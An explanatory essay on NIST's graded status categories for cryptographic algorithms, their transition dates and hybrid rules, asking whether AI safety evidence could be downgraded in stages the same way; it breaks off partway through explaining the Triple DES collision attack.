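# NIST's graded status categories for cryptographic algorithms, and whether AI safety evidence could use them

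## What NIST's transition guidance is for

In Special Publication 800-131A, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells federal agencies which cryptographic algorithms they may still use, at what key lengths and for what purposes. NIST gives each algorithm one of four statuses (acceptable, deprecated, legacy use or disallowed) and often publishes the date of a downgrade years ahead. The scheme may also be useful for artificial intelligence (AI) safety, because AI developers support their safety claims with test results that also go out of date, and someone has to decide what old results can still be used for.

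### Keys, encryption, signatures and hashes

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the right key. A key is a number, usually a secret one, and its length in bits determines how many keys are possible. The algorithm is normally public, so secrecy depends on the key. For example, anyone can read the specification of AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST published in 2001. AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so two parties who have never met need a way to agree on one over a connection that others can monitor. Cryptographers call this key establishment. It relies on public-key algorithms such as Diffie–Hellman and RSA, in which each party shares a public key and keeps the matching private key secret.

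A digital signature also uses a key pair. The signer computes the signature from the document and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document and the key. The signer signs a document once, but others may verify the signature thousands of times over the following decades to check that a contract or software update is genuine. An agency can stop signing with a weak algorithm tomorrow, but it may still need to verify twenty years of archives signed with it. NIST therefore separates applying protection (encrypting, signing, establishing keys) from processing already protected information (decrypting, verifying).

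A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string. Signers sign the hash instead of the full document, which is faster but makes the signature only as secure as the hash function. An attacker who can construct a harmless document and a harmful one with the same hash, called a collision, can get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the harmful one.

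### Security strength in bits

Cryptographers express how hard a cryptographic algorithm is to break as its security strength. A strength of *n* bits means that the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ operations, so each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. This number is an upper estimate. Barker and Roginsky (2019) explain in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, the edition of SP 800-131A now in force, that it holds only if the key is random enough and refers only to attacks by classical (non-quantum) computers.

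Three strengths matter for the federal rules. The times below assume an imaginary machine that performs a billion billion operations a second.

| Security strength | Time to break | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key | Federal minimum for applying protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 2 weeks | 1,024 bits | 160 bits | before 2014 |
| 112 bits | 165 million years | 2,048 bits | 224 bits | since 2014 |
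| 128 bits | 11 trillion years | 3,072 bits | 256 bits | planned for 2030 |

The key lengths differ so much because the algorithms are attacked in different ways. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who factors that product can work out the private key. Factoring is far quicker than trying every possible key, so RSA needs a product of about 925 decimal digits to reach 128 bits of strength. Elliptic-curve algorithms rely on a different problem, for which the number of steps in the best known general attack is roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, so a 256-bit key gives 128 bits of strength. Regenscheid (2026), in slides on NIST's post-quantum work, lists RSA-3072 and the common curve P-256 at the same classical strength, with public keys of 384 and 64 bytes respectively.

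Raising the minimum from 80 to 112 bits multiplied an attacker's work by about four billion, and raising it to 128 multiplies that work by another 65,536. NIST's general key-management guidance sets a date for the move to 128 bits, and NIST has started including the move in narrower documents. In a bulletin of 19 November, NIST (2026) announced that it would raise the minimum to 128 bits in its guideline on TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic.

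A security strength that meets the minimum on the day of encryption may still be too low for the data. Barker and Roginsky give the example of information that must stay secret for 15 years. For an agency encrypting it in 2019, a strength of 112 bits was permissible but not sufficient, because the 15 years ran past 2030. The owner of the data has to choose a strength for the whole period, based on a forecast of what attackers will be able to do by the end of it.

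### Why an unchanged algorithm gets weaker

RSA's arithmetic hasn't changed since 1977, but its security strength can still fall, because that figure is based on the best known attack and people keep looking for better ones.

The hash function SHA-1 is the standard example. Its output is 160 bits long, so finding a collision should have taken about 2⁸⁰ operations. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues showed how to find one in about 2⁶⁹, roughly two thousand times fewer. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced an actual collision, although SHA-1 itself had not changed.

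Bad news of this kind doesn't always lower the number, at least at first. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic shared results on lattices, the mathematical structures beneath several of NIST's new post-quantum standards (algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers). The most prominent was a quantum attack on certain lattice problems. According to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, the attack would reduce the benefit of scaling the standards up, but at the sizes in use it needs vastly more computation than known attacks. The group expects improvements to the attack soon and does not know whether they will ever make it practical. In a statement of 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in the standards and that re-evaluating existing projections was "both prudent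 and urgent", given how quickly AI is improving as an analytic tool.

Falling computing prices weaken an algorithm at a fairly predictable rate. Each time the price of an operation halves, an attacker can perform twice as many on the same budget, which effectively removes one bit of security. After 32 halvings, breaking an algorithm with 112 bits of security would cost what breaking one with 80 bits costs today. Planners can forecast that trend with some confidence, but they can't do the same for new attacks on hash functions. NIST's dates have to cover both kinds of risk, and whether a published schedule is useful or misleading depends largely on the difference between them.

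Quantum computers are a separate threat. In 1994 Peter Shor described a quantum algorithm that would efficiently factor large numbers and solve the elliptic-curve problem. A somewhat longer key gives little protection against it, so NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 at every approved key size (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to carry out the attack (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

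Waiting until such a machine exists would be too late to protect encrypted data, because an adversary can record ciphertext today and decrypt it when the machine arrives, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, describes this tactic as NIST's reason for moving long-lived and especially sensitive data first. The same danger exists without quantum computers. In 2019, Barker and Roginsky warned that someone may have captured data that agencies had sent over public networks under older, 80-bit protection, and may since have decrypted it.

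### The document, its reach and its editions

NIST writes SP 800-131A under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, and the Act makes NIST responsible for minimum security requirements on federal information systems. The guidance covers federal agencies protecting sensitive but unclassified information. The word "shall" marks a requirement for the government, while companies and other organisations may follow the guidance voluntarily. It does not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of them expressly approve. Those systems get separate instructions. In December 2026, for example, the National Security Agency issued its own guidance telling the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*.

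SP 800-131A records the status of each algorithm that NIST specifies elsewhere, in its Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) and other Special Publications. The general reasoning is in a much longer companion, SP 800-57 Part 1, which covers the management of keys from creation to destruction. It contains the estimates of security strength and the general method for moving from one algorithm to the next.

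For now the companion also contains time frames for approval, so an agency has two places to look for a date. NIST published a draft of the companion's sixth revision in December 2025. In that draft, *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) drops the time frames and refers the reader to SP 800-131A instead. If NIST adopts the change, the estimates of strength and the decisions about status will be in separate documents. That seems sensible, because how hard an algorithm is to break is a technical finding, whereas the date on which agencies must stop using it also depends on how fast they can replace it.

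NIST has published three final editions of the guidance. *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2011), the first, came out in January 2011, ahead of the move from 80 to 112 bits. Revision 1 followed on 6 November 2015. Revision 2, quoted above, came out in March 2019. Its main addition was a schedule for retiring Triple DES, an encryption algorithm descended from a 1970s standard.

Revision 3 of *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) is still a draft. It was released on 21 October 2024, with comments due by 4 December. Barker and Roginsky propose to retire the older signature algorithm DSA for making new signatures and to set a schedule for phasing out SHA-1 and hash functions with 224-bit outputs. They also discuss the move to 128 bits and to quantum-resistant algorithms. No final version appears in NIST's *News & Updates* from 25 June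 to 22 October 2026, or in a separate list of NIST announcements.

The quantum schedule is probably the reason for the delay. In their note to reviewers, Barker and Roginsky wrote that NIST was still developing that schedule and would revise SP 800-131A to match. NIST finalized the schedule only on 27 October 2026, in a separate report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Cooper, 2026), which describes how it plans to replace the vulnerable algorithms. The edition of SP 800-131A in force is now seven years old. It gives no dates for the quantum transition and leaves the move to 128 bits to a future revision. The statuses are only as current as the last revision, so an agency that read only this edition would miss the two largest changes ahead of it.

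### Safety cases and the ageing of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, and AI developers have begun to write them too. An evidence item is one test result, analysis or record that a safety case relies on.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and argues that it would not meaningfully help someone break into computer networks. The evidence might include a test in which ten specialists spent two weeks trying to get such help and failed. A year later the record of that test has not changed, but users have found better ways of prompting the model, the developer has connected it to new tools, and other specialists have learned what the first ten should have tried. The test result is now in much the same position as SHA-1 in 2006. Nobody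 has shown that the system fails in practice, but the old estimate of how hard it would be to make it fail no longer holds.

Should AI safety evidence be downgraded in stages as it ages? A developer could keep treating a result as valid until someone withdraws it. NIST's practice suggests an alternative, in which people could first use the result only by accepting a known risk, then only to understand decisions already based on it, and finally not at all.

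## The four statuses and what each permits

Most of SP 800-131A consists of tables, in which each row assigns one of the four statuses to an algorithm for a given use and, usually, a range of key lengths. Definitions near the front of the document set out what each status permits, and Barker and Roginsky have reworded them from one edition to the next. The 2024 draft would settle several points that the 2019 definitions leave open.

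### How the definitions have changed

| Status | 2019 edition (in force) | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Safe to use, with no known security risk if people follow the guidance | Approved for use under the associated guidance |
| Deprecated | Usable, but the user must accept some security risk | Usable, but with some security risk, which the data owner must examine before deciding |
| Legacy use | Usable only on information that is already protected | The same, with advice on how far to trust the result |
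| Disallowed | No longer allowed for applying protection | No longer allowed for the stated purpose |

In 2019, Barker and Roginsky called an acceptable algorithm safe to use and added that "no security risk is currently known". A single published attack can make that claim about the algorithm false while the table still lists it as acceptable. In the draft, they define "acceptable" as approved for use, which describes NIST's decision and stays true until NIST decides otherwise.

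The draft doesn't explain the change, and its list of revisions mentions only the longer discussion of legacy use. Quantum computing is a plausible reason. The draft lists RSA with 3,072-bit keys as acceptable, and it would be strange to say those keys carry no known risk a few pages after warning that large quantum computers will threaten RSA.

The new wording is easier to defend but less informative. An agency that sees "acceptable" can now infer only that NIST permits the algorithm, not that cryptographers know of no problem with it. Anyone who grades AI safety tests would face the same choice between a label meaning that nobody has found a flaw in a result and one meaning that some authority still accepts it.

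Under the 2019 wording, the user of a deprecated algorithm "must accept some security risk", which someone can do without knowing what the risk is. The draft instead requires the data owner (the person or organisation to whom the information belongs) to examine the risk and decide whether to use the algorithm. Barker and Roginsky give no method for this and don't ask for a written record. The draft's glossary still has a shorter definition that omits the data owner's duty.

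Deprecation can also have effects that its definition doesn't require. Moody (2024) announced the first draft of NIST's quantum schedule, IR 8547, in a public mailing list post titled *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (the title misnumbers the report). In the discussion that followed, John Mattsson of Ericsson objected that "deprecated" would also cover hardware already in the field, much of which nobody can update. An organisation that wanted to use only acceptable cryptography would have to replace almost all of its equipment before 2031. The definition would let it assess the risk and keep using that equipment. But if its customers or its own policy require acceptable algorithms, deprecation has the effect of a ban, years before the official one.

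"Disallowed" had no formal definition at first. Barker and Roginsky used it in the tables of the 2011 edition but left it out of their list of defined terms. Roginsky and Vassilev (2015), in *SP 800-131A Transitions and Related Implementation Guidance*, described it to an industry audience as the status of every algorithm and key size that falls into no other category. So an algorithm that NIST has never looked at is disallowed by default, as is one that cryptographers broke in the 1990s.

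The 2019 definition covered only applying protection. The draft's phrase, "the stated purpose", is wider because the purpose can also be decryption or verification, but narrower because the ban covers only the purpose in that row of the table. The draft's glossary keeps the 2019 definition here too, so an engineer who looks up the word there will find the rule that the main text replaces.

NIST sometimes disallows algorithms that nobody has broken. The 2019 edition accepts the signature algorithm DSA at a strength of 128 bits, which is above the federal minimum, but the draft disallows it for new signatures at every strength. Barker and Roginsky cite no attack, noting only that the current edition of the federal signature standard no longer specifies DSA.

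### The fifth status: restricted

Until 2015 NIST had another status, "restricted", which Barker and Roginsky defined in 2011 as deprecated with additional limits on use. The main case was an old form of Triple DES that uses two keys. Agencies could encrypt only a limited amount of data with it before changing the keys.

The limit follows from how the best known attack works. The attacker collects blocks of original text paired with their ciphertext, all encrypted under the same key. With 2ⁿ pairs, the attack takes about 2¹²⁰⁻ⁿ operations, so 2⁴⁰ pairs reduce the security strength to 80 bits. If the agency encrypts at most 2²⁰ blocks under one key, the attacker can collect at most 2²⁰ pairs, and the strength stays at 100 bits. That was less than the 112 bits NIST wanted, but an attack would take about a million times as many operations as at 80 bits.

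A Triple DES block is 8 bytes, so the limit was roughly 8 megabytes per key, and an agency needed about 120 keys to encrypt a gigabyte. NIST applied the limit from the start of 2011 to the end of 2015, including to keys already in use. It then disallowed two-key Triple DES for encryption. Roginsky and Vassilev said in a November 2015 talk that the category would disappear at the same time, and the 2019 edition no longer defines the term.

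NIST still sets limits of this kind, but it now writes them as conditions on the remaining statuses. One example is the limit on format-preserving encryption, which can turn a nine-digit account number into another nine-digit number so that old databases can store the result. Barker and Roginsky's 2024 draft lists one method for this, FF1, as acceptable if there are at least one million possible inputs and disallowed if there are fewer. FF1 is therefore acceptable for nine-digit numbers but disallowed for the three-digit code on the back of a payment card, which has only a thousand possible values.

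Dropping the fifth label, "restricted", made the scheme easier to learn. But "acceptable" can come with a condition, which is easier to overlook without the "restricted" label as a warning.

### Applying and processing have separate statuses

An algorithm can be disallowed and allowed for legacy use on the same day, so the four statuses (acceptable, deprecated, legacy use and disallowed) do not form a single ranking. Under the disallowed status, agencies may not use the algorithm to encrypt or sign new information, but under legacy use they may still decrypt or verify old information with it. A rule in the draft links these two statuses.

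| Status for applying protection | Status for processing protected information |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Deprecated | Acceptable |
| Disallowed | Legacy use |

There are three statuses for applying protection and two for processing, and only "acceptable" is in both sets. An agency that knows an algorithm's status for encrypting can usually infer its status for decrypting. The reverse doesn't work, because an algorithm that is "acceptable" for decrypting may be either "acceptable" or "deprecated" for encrypting.

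The middle row of the table is new. The 2011 edition deprecated signing at 80 bits of strength from 2011 through 2013, but classed verifying such signatures as legacy use from the end of 2010. If one agency signed a document with a 1,024-bit RSA key in 2012, which was still allowed, another agency that checked the signature an hour later was already handling legacy material. The draft removes this mismatch by letting agencies verify a type of signature in the normal way for as long as they may still create it.

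However, under the old arrangement, the recipient of a signed document did get a warning. The signer chooses the algorithm, but the recipient is harmed if someone forges the signature. Under the draft, the data owner on the signing side has to examine the risk of a deprecated algorithm, while a recipient who looks up its status for verification sees only "acceptable". Barker and Roginsky warn that the risk of deprecated and legacy algorithms grows with time, but nothing in that status shows the recipient that the warning applies.

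The split is awkward for key establishment. The 2019 edition disallows key agreement below 112 bits, while the draft's table lists the same case as "legacy use". According to the text below the table, starting a new exchange at that strength is still disallowed, and legacy use covers only processing information from an earlier exchange. An agency might need to do this to recover the key to an archived message.

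Legacy use also covers only what the rules once allowed. KMAC, a method for computing a short tag that reveals whether anyone has altered a message, is the clearest case. NIST approved it only after the federal minimum had risen to 112 bits, so no agency could have followed the rules and produced a KMAC tag with a shorter key. The draft therefore disallows checking such tags as well as making them. For RSA signatures, legacy use permits verification only down to 1,024 bits, the shortest length that NIST ever approved. In 2019 Barker and Roginsky wrote that agencies must treat the risk of anything shorter as unacceptable.

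One entry in the draft, for the format-preserving method FF3, doesn't follow the pairing rule. FF3 is disallowed, and the table has no separate line for decryption. Under the rule, agencies could still decrypt data they had already encrypted with FF3, but they can't confirm this from the draft, so an agency with an FF3 database would have to ask.

### What a status applies to

NIST gives a status to an algorithm at a certain key length, in a certain mode and for a certain purpose, not to the algorithm alone. For example, the status of RSA signatures depends on key length.

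| RSA key | Security strength | Signing, 2019 edition | Signing, 2024 draft | Verifying, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 80 bits | Disallowed | Disallowed | Legacy use |
| 2,048 bits | 112 bits | Acceptable | Acceptable through 2030, then deprecated | Acceptable |
| 3,072 bits | 128 bits | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

In the draft, Barker and Roginsky put an asterisk beside the acceptable and deprecated RSA entries to show that the quantum schedule would affect them. The first version of that schedule would have kept the longer keys acceptable until NIST disallowed them in 2035, with no stage in between. In an early reply to Moody, Mike Gardiner found it odd that algorithms could still be acceptable a few months before NIST disallowed them, and asked why NIST didn't deprecate them all earlier. The final schedule deprecates them all after 2030, and according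 to EconoTimes NIST will disallow them after 2035. If NIST keeps the pairing rule, every existing RSA signature made at an approved length will then move to legacy use, including those with very long keys.

The tables sort RSA keys by security strength, and Mike Ounsworth, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that what falls in each row could change over time. After a big advance in factoring, a key could drop out of its row even if NIST hadn't changed the table. The draft partly guards against this by also giving key lengths in bits, for example from 2,048 up to 3,072 for the middle row. But after such an advance the two descriptions would conflict, and an agency would need to know which one applies.

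An algorithm's status can depend as much on what it is used for as on its key length. RSA works on numbers as large as the key, so software has to pad a short message to that size first. A common padding format from the 1990s, PKCS #1 version 1.5, has one variant for signatures and another for encrypting keys. The draft accepts the signature variant with 2,048-bit keys until the end of 2030. The encryption variant has been disallowed at every key length since the end of 2023. In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decrypt a message in this format by sending altered copies of it to a server and noting which ones it rejected. The attack doesn't forge signatures, and a longer RSA key doesn't prevent it.

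AES shows why the mode matters. It encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and a mode of operation is a procedure for applying it to a longer message. The simplest mode, ECB (electronic codebook), encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical blocks of input become identical blocks of ciphertext. If someone encrypts a picture this way, its outline is often still visible in the result, even though AES itself has worked correctly.

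The draft lists AES as acceptable at all three key lengths but disallows ECB for encrypting secret data. Decrypting old ECB files counts as legacy use. ECB also remains acceptable for some uses that involve no secret message, such as a login protocol in which a device encrypts a random number to prove that it has a key. Whether AES with a 256-bit key is allowed, disallowed or allowed only for old files therefore depends on the mode and the purpose. ECB's new status will begin only when NIST publishes the final revision, which is also the draft's cut-off for legacy decryption. Until then, the 2019 edition accepts AES in all approved modes.

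### The owner can tighten a status but not loosen it

NIST doesn't know what each agency uses an algorithm for, so it leaves part of the decision to the user or the user's organisation, who decide how much risk is tolerable and how to reduce it. According to the 2019 edition, a deprecated or legacy algorithm counts as disallowed for users who find its risk too high.

The draft keeps the rule but ties it to the application instead of the user. Agencies "shall" consider an algorithm disallowed for any application where the risk is unacceptable. This is more precise, since the same office may run a cafeteria booking system and a payroll system. But the draft no longer specifies who sets the tolerable level of risk. For deprecated algorithms it is presumably the data owner, though for legacy use it's harder to say, because the owner of an old document and the person relying on its signature may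 work for different organisations.

Suppose an agency in 2012 wanted to sign a ten-year contract with a 1,024-bit RSA key. The key's status was deprecated, so the table allowed it. But Barker and Roginsky had warned in 2011 that the risk was especially critical for signatures that had to remain valid after the end of 2013. An agency that heeded the warning would have concluded that the key was disallowed for the contract, but it might still have used the key to sign a notice that expired in a week. Because the risk rises with time, it would also have had to reassess the risk before each new use.

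An agency can treat a deprecated algorithm as disallowed, but not the reverse, even when little is at stake. Mattsson's complaint about the quantum schedule, in the discussion that Moody began, was essentially about this restriction. He asked why an internet-connected toaster should follow the same timetable as systems that protect classified data for decades, and proposed that industry bodies set priorities according to the value of what each device protects. Sebastien Riou of the security company PQShield replied that an attacker who controlled many toasters could strain the electricity grid by switching them all on and off together, and he doubted that industry bodies would take this into account.

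Mattsson has a point that the tables are crude because they have no column for stakes. But Riou's example shows why NIST might not want owners to loosen a status themselves. An owner can judge the damage to its own data fairly well, but has less reason to think about damage to others. A rule that lets owners only tighten a status avoids relying on their judgement of damage to others, where it is weakest. The deprecated status does rely on the owner's judgement, and the owner's examination is the only safeguard.

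### Combined algorithms and the minimum rule

Real systems rarely use one algorithm at a time. An attacker can forge a signature either by breaking the signing algorithm or by finding a collision in the hash function. A sensible attacker picks the cheaper route, and so both the 2019 edition and the draft contain a minimum rule:

strength of the signature ≤ min(strength of the signing algorithm, strength of the hash function)

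The relevant strength of a hash function is its collision resistance, which is at most half the length of its output. SHA-256 therefore provides 128 bits of strength and SHA-224 provides 112. A signature made with a 3,072-bit RSA key has 128 bits of strength with SHA-256 but only 112 with SHA-224. A 15,360-bit RSA key provides 256 bits by itself, but using it with SHA-256 still limits the signature to 128 bits and makes signing slower.

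The rule gives only an upper limit on strength, since other parts of the system can reduce it further. The most important of these is key generation. If a faulty random number generator can produce only a million different keys, an attacker can try them all, however good the algorithm is. A change in a generator's status can therefore affect the algorithms that use its keys. Roginsky and Vassilev warned in their slides that several older generators would become disallowed at the end of 2015, and that this would retroactively affect every algorithm in a product that took its keys from them.

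Checking the status of each part separately is not enough, because a combination of acceptable parts may not be acceptable. The draft's example is key wrapping, which means encrypting one key with another and protecting the result against tampering. A single method designed for both tasks is acceptable. An agency can also combine an approved encryption method with an approved method for detecting changes, but Barker and Roginsky mark such combinations as deprecated until NIST provides guidance on using them securely. The order of the steps matters, for instance, because software that decrypts a message before checking it for tampering may reveal something about the contents through its error messages.

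The separate statuses can also conflict. On 13 November 2024, the day after Moody announced the first quantum schedule, the cryptographer Paulo Barreto noticed that it disallowed symmetric cryptography at the 112-bit level in 2030, presumably including hash functions with 224-bit outputs. But elliptic-curve signatures at the same level, which are naturally paired with those hash functions, would only be deprecated in 2030 and remain usable until 2035. Barreto thought "something is a bit off" and suggested that "disallowed" might be a typo for "deprecated".

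The dates were probably intentional. Barker and Roginsky had proposed the same pair in their own draft three weeks earlier and had given a reason. Block ciphers and hash functions will move to 128-bit security at the start of 2031, as NIST had long planned. For signatures and key establishment, NIST wanted to spare agencies two moves in quick succession, first to longer RSA and elliptic-curve keys and then to quantum-resistant algorithms. It let the 112-bit versions continue as deprecated because it judged that they were in no imminent danger. Barker and Roginsky also asked reviewers whether retiring the 224-bit hash functions at the end of 2030 would be too great a burden, so they had chosen that date deliberately, though tentatively.

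The mismatch is awkward but manageable. Barreto slightly overstated the case by describing the short hash functions as required for these signatures. A signer can use SHA-256 with a 224-bit elliptic-curve key, and the signing algorithm then discards the last 32 bits of the hash. Oddly, this means that after 2030 an agency may sign with SHA-256 cut down to 224 bits but not with SHA-224, even though both have a security strength of 112 bits. NIST's reasons for both dates concern the cost of switching, but the tables show only the statuses.

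### Why a disallowed algorithm can stay in a hybrid

The minimum rule applies when an attacker needs to break only one part. A hybrid reverses the situation. In hybrid key establishment, two parties agree on one secret with an old algorithm, such as elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, and on another with a new quantum-resistant one, such as NIST's standard ML-KEM. They then compute the encryption key from both secrets together. An attacker who learns only one of them still can't work out the key, so a well-designed hybrid is at least as strong as its stronger part:

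strength of the hybrid ≥ max(strength of the old algorithm, strength of the new algorithm)

Engineers like hybrids because they don't fully trust either algorithm on its own. A quantum computer would break the old one, and the new one may have undiscovered weaknesses. Mattsson added that many early implementations of new algorithms have severe bugs. Mattsson also predicted that a firm 2035 deadline would push most of the telecoms industry towards hybrids, because companies would have to put the first available implementations into production.

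Within about an hour of Moody's announcement, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked whether a hybrid could still include the older algorithm after NIST disallowed it. The first replies differed. One reader concluded that elliptic curves would be disallowed after 2035, whether alone or in a hybrid. Mattsson assumed that the hybrid would still be allowed but that the older algorithm would no longer count toward its security strength. On this reading, a hybrid of ML-KEM at its lowest level with a 521-bit elliptic curve has a strength of 256 bits until 2035 and 128 bits afterwards.

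Andrew Regenscheid of NIST confirmed the next day that the ban was not meant to cover hybrids that include an approved quantum-resistant algorithm. He wrote that NIST would accept a disallowed algorithm next to an approved one, provided that the scheme remains secure when only the approved algorithm is. Agencies may no longer use a disallowed algorithm "for the stated purpose", and they have to assume that attackers can forge its signatures or recover its keys, as with an algorithm that NIST never approved. In the formula, the disallowed algorithm counts as zero, so the result is the maximum of zero and 128, which is 128.

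This also explains why the draft's definition refers to a stated purpose. In a hybrid, agencies rely entirely on the approved algorithm to protect the data and include the other in case the approved one fails. If "disallowed" meant that an algorithm could not appear anywhere in a system, agencies would have to remove a layer that still protects against attackers without a quantum computer.

Gardiner opposed keeping that layer, arguing that a hybrid needs more code and gives attackers more places to look, and that the resulting bugs would do harm for only a few years' benefit. Mattsson compared the second algorithm to the second strap on a pair of braces, since cutting one doesn't make the trousers fall down. Mattsson is right about the mathematics, and Regenscheid's condition makes that point part of the rule. Gardiner's objection is about software, where a bug in the code joining the two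 algorithms can defeat both. The lattice results of November 2026 strengthen the case for hybrids somewhat, because they are a reminder that the new algorithms may weaken too.

A change of status can cause trouble in a hybrid even when the rule is clear. NIST's guidance on deriving keys describes joining the two secrets end to end, with the secret from an approved method first. Darren Johnson of Thales asked what would happen in 2035 to protocols that put the elliptic-curve secret first. That secret would then come from a disallowed method, although the second would still be good. Internet engineers were already choosing the order to suit the rule. One proposal for web traffic put the ML-KEM secret first in one of its hybrids and second in another, depending on which half was expected to have approved and certified software. Russ Housley, another participant, warned that everyone would have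 to change working software when NIST withdrew its approval.

Regenscheid said that NIST would provide further rules in a revision of that guidance and in SP 800-227, a guideline on methods such as ML-KEM, which NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page lists as final since 18 September 2025. In October 2025, Mattsson asked NIST to state the other half of the principle and disallow any hybrid that makes the new algorithm weaker. For example, ML-KEM by itself withstands an attacker who sends altered ciphertexts and watches how the recipient reacts, but a carelessly designed hybrid may be safe only against an attacker who just listens. In some signature hybrids, an attacker who can break the old algorithm can turn one valid signature into another on the same document, which the new algorithm alone would have prevented. These designs would fail Regenscheid's test if "secure" means as secure as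 the approved algorithm is by itself, but they could pass it under a looser reading. Ivezic notes that the final quantum report confirms a route for hybrid key exchange through FIPS 140, the federal standard for testing cryptographic products.

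## How a dated downgrade works

A transition date puts months or years between NIST's announcement that it will disallow a weakened algorithm and the ban itself, so agencies can keep existing systems running while they buy and test replacements. NIST could disallow the algorithm on the day of the announcement, but every agency that still relied on it would then have to break the rule or switch off a working system. Suppliers also learn from the date when the federal market for the old algorithm will close, which they couldn't learn from a general warning that it is getting weaker.

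Before the final date, NIST can also bar new systems from using the algorithm. Otherwise, in the last week, an agency could install a device with a ten-year life and then ask for more time. NIST had no such rule when it raised the minimum strength from 80 to 112 bits, but it added one when it retired Triple DES.

### From 80 to 112 bits

NIST changed its mind twice about when 80 bits of security would stop being enough. A June 2002 draft of its key-management guideline allowed that strength until 2015, according to *Recommended key sizes and lifespans* (Frantz, 2002), a mailing-list message. The guideline published in August 2005, SP 800-57 Part 1, moved the date up to the end of 2010. After that, the minimum would be 112 bits until the end of 2030, and then 128 bits.

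Before 2005, agencies had no minimum. NIST acknowledged in a one-page transition plan of March 2006 that they had only had "industry best practices" to go by. The plan gave agencies still below 80 bits fourteen months, until 19 May 2007, to reach that level, and they had to accept the risk in the meantime. Agencies had nearly five years to reach 112 bits.

The 2010 date was based on a forecast. Barker and Roginsky explain in an appendix to the 2011 edition of SP 800-131A that, according to research available in 2005, attackers would have broken 1,024-bit RSA keys by 2010 or be close to it. Factoring then progressed more slowly than expected. Researchers first reported factoring a 768-bit RSA number in December 2009, after six months of computation, and estimated that a 1,024-bit number would be a thousand times harder. Barker and Roginsky concluded that factoring one would probably not be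 realistic for another six or seven years.

A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so this estimate implies that attackers' capacity would double about every eight months. Computers alone were improving much more slowly, so the estimate was cautious, and it still put the first break in about 2016. NIST moved the deadline to the end of 2013, which left a margin of two or three years.

Bos and colleagues (2009) had reached a similar view in *On the security of 1024-bit RSA and 160-bit elliptic curve cryptography*. They considered what an open community effort could achieve, not what an intelligence agency might do in secret, and judged the risk to 1,024-bit RSA small until at least 2014. They expected 160-bit elliptic-curve keys to last much longer and would have been surprised if a public effort had made noticeable progress toward breaking them by 2020. NIST nevertheless gave both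 the same deadline because it counted both as 80-bit.

Barker and Roginsky's second reason for the extension was that some widely used protocols still required 1,024-bit keys. Slow progress in factoring meant that the old date had been too early, but the protocols would have been an argument for delay even if factoring had progressed as forecast.

The 2005 plan would have required 112 bits from January 2011. In the edition published that month, Barker and Roginsky only "strongly recommended" 112 bits from 2011 and required it from 2014, with lower strengths deprecated in between.

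| Period | Signing with a 1,024-bit RSA key | Verifying such a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Through 31 December 2010 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1 January 2011 to 31 December 2013 | Deprecated | Legacy use |
| After 31 December 2013 | Disallowed | Legacy use |

Not every 80-bit algorithm got the extra time. SKIPJACK, a cipher that the National Security Agency designed for an unpopular government scheme of the 1990s, went straight from acceptable to disallowed for encryption at the end of 2010. Few systems used it, which is probably why NIST skipped the deprecated period.

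The 2013 date also applied to SHA-1 signatures, but NIST made an exception. In November 2015 Roginsky and Vassilev said agencies could still use SHA-1 for RSA signatures within TLS and SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, as long as the RSA key was strong enough. The risk was presumably smaller because a signature that only proves who is at the other end of a connection has to resist forgery for a few moments rather than decades.

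Organisations outside government planned around the date too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told everyone involved in secure web transactions not to expect support for 1,024-bit keys after 31 December 2013. It added that it might bring the date forward substantially if researchers found new attacks, so the date didn't guarantee that the keys would be safe until then.

### Triple DES and the Sweet32 attack

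Triple DES runs the older cipher DES three times on each block, with three keys known together as a key bundle. It was meant as an interim replacement for DES. With three different keys it has a security strength of 112 bits, so on strength alone agencies could have kept using it until the end of 2030. Its weakness is its 64-bit blocks, which are half as long as AES blocks.

The trouble shows up in CBC, a common mode of operation. Before encrypting a block of text *m*, the software combines it with the previous block of ciphertext *c*:

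cᵢ = E(mᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁)

E stands for encryption with the key, and ⊕ compares two blocks bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Under one key, E never turns two different inputs into the same output. So if two ciphertext blocks are identical, which cryptographers again call a collision, their inputs were identical too, and it follows that

mᵢ ⊕ mⱼ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ cⱼ₋₁

An eavesdropper can see everything on the right-hand side. If they also know one of the two text blocks, they can work out the other without the key.

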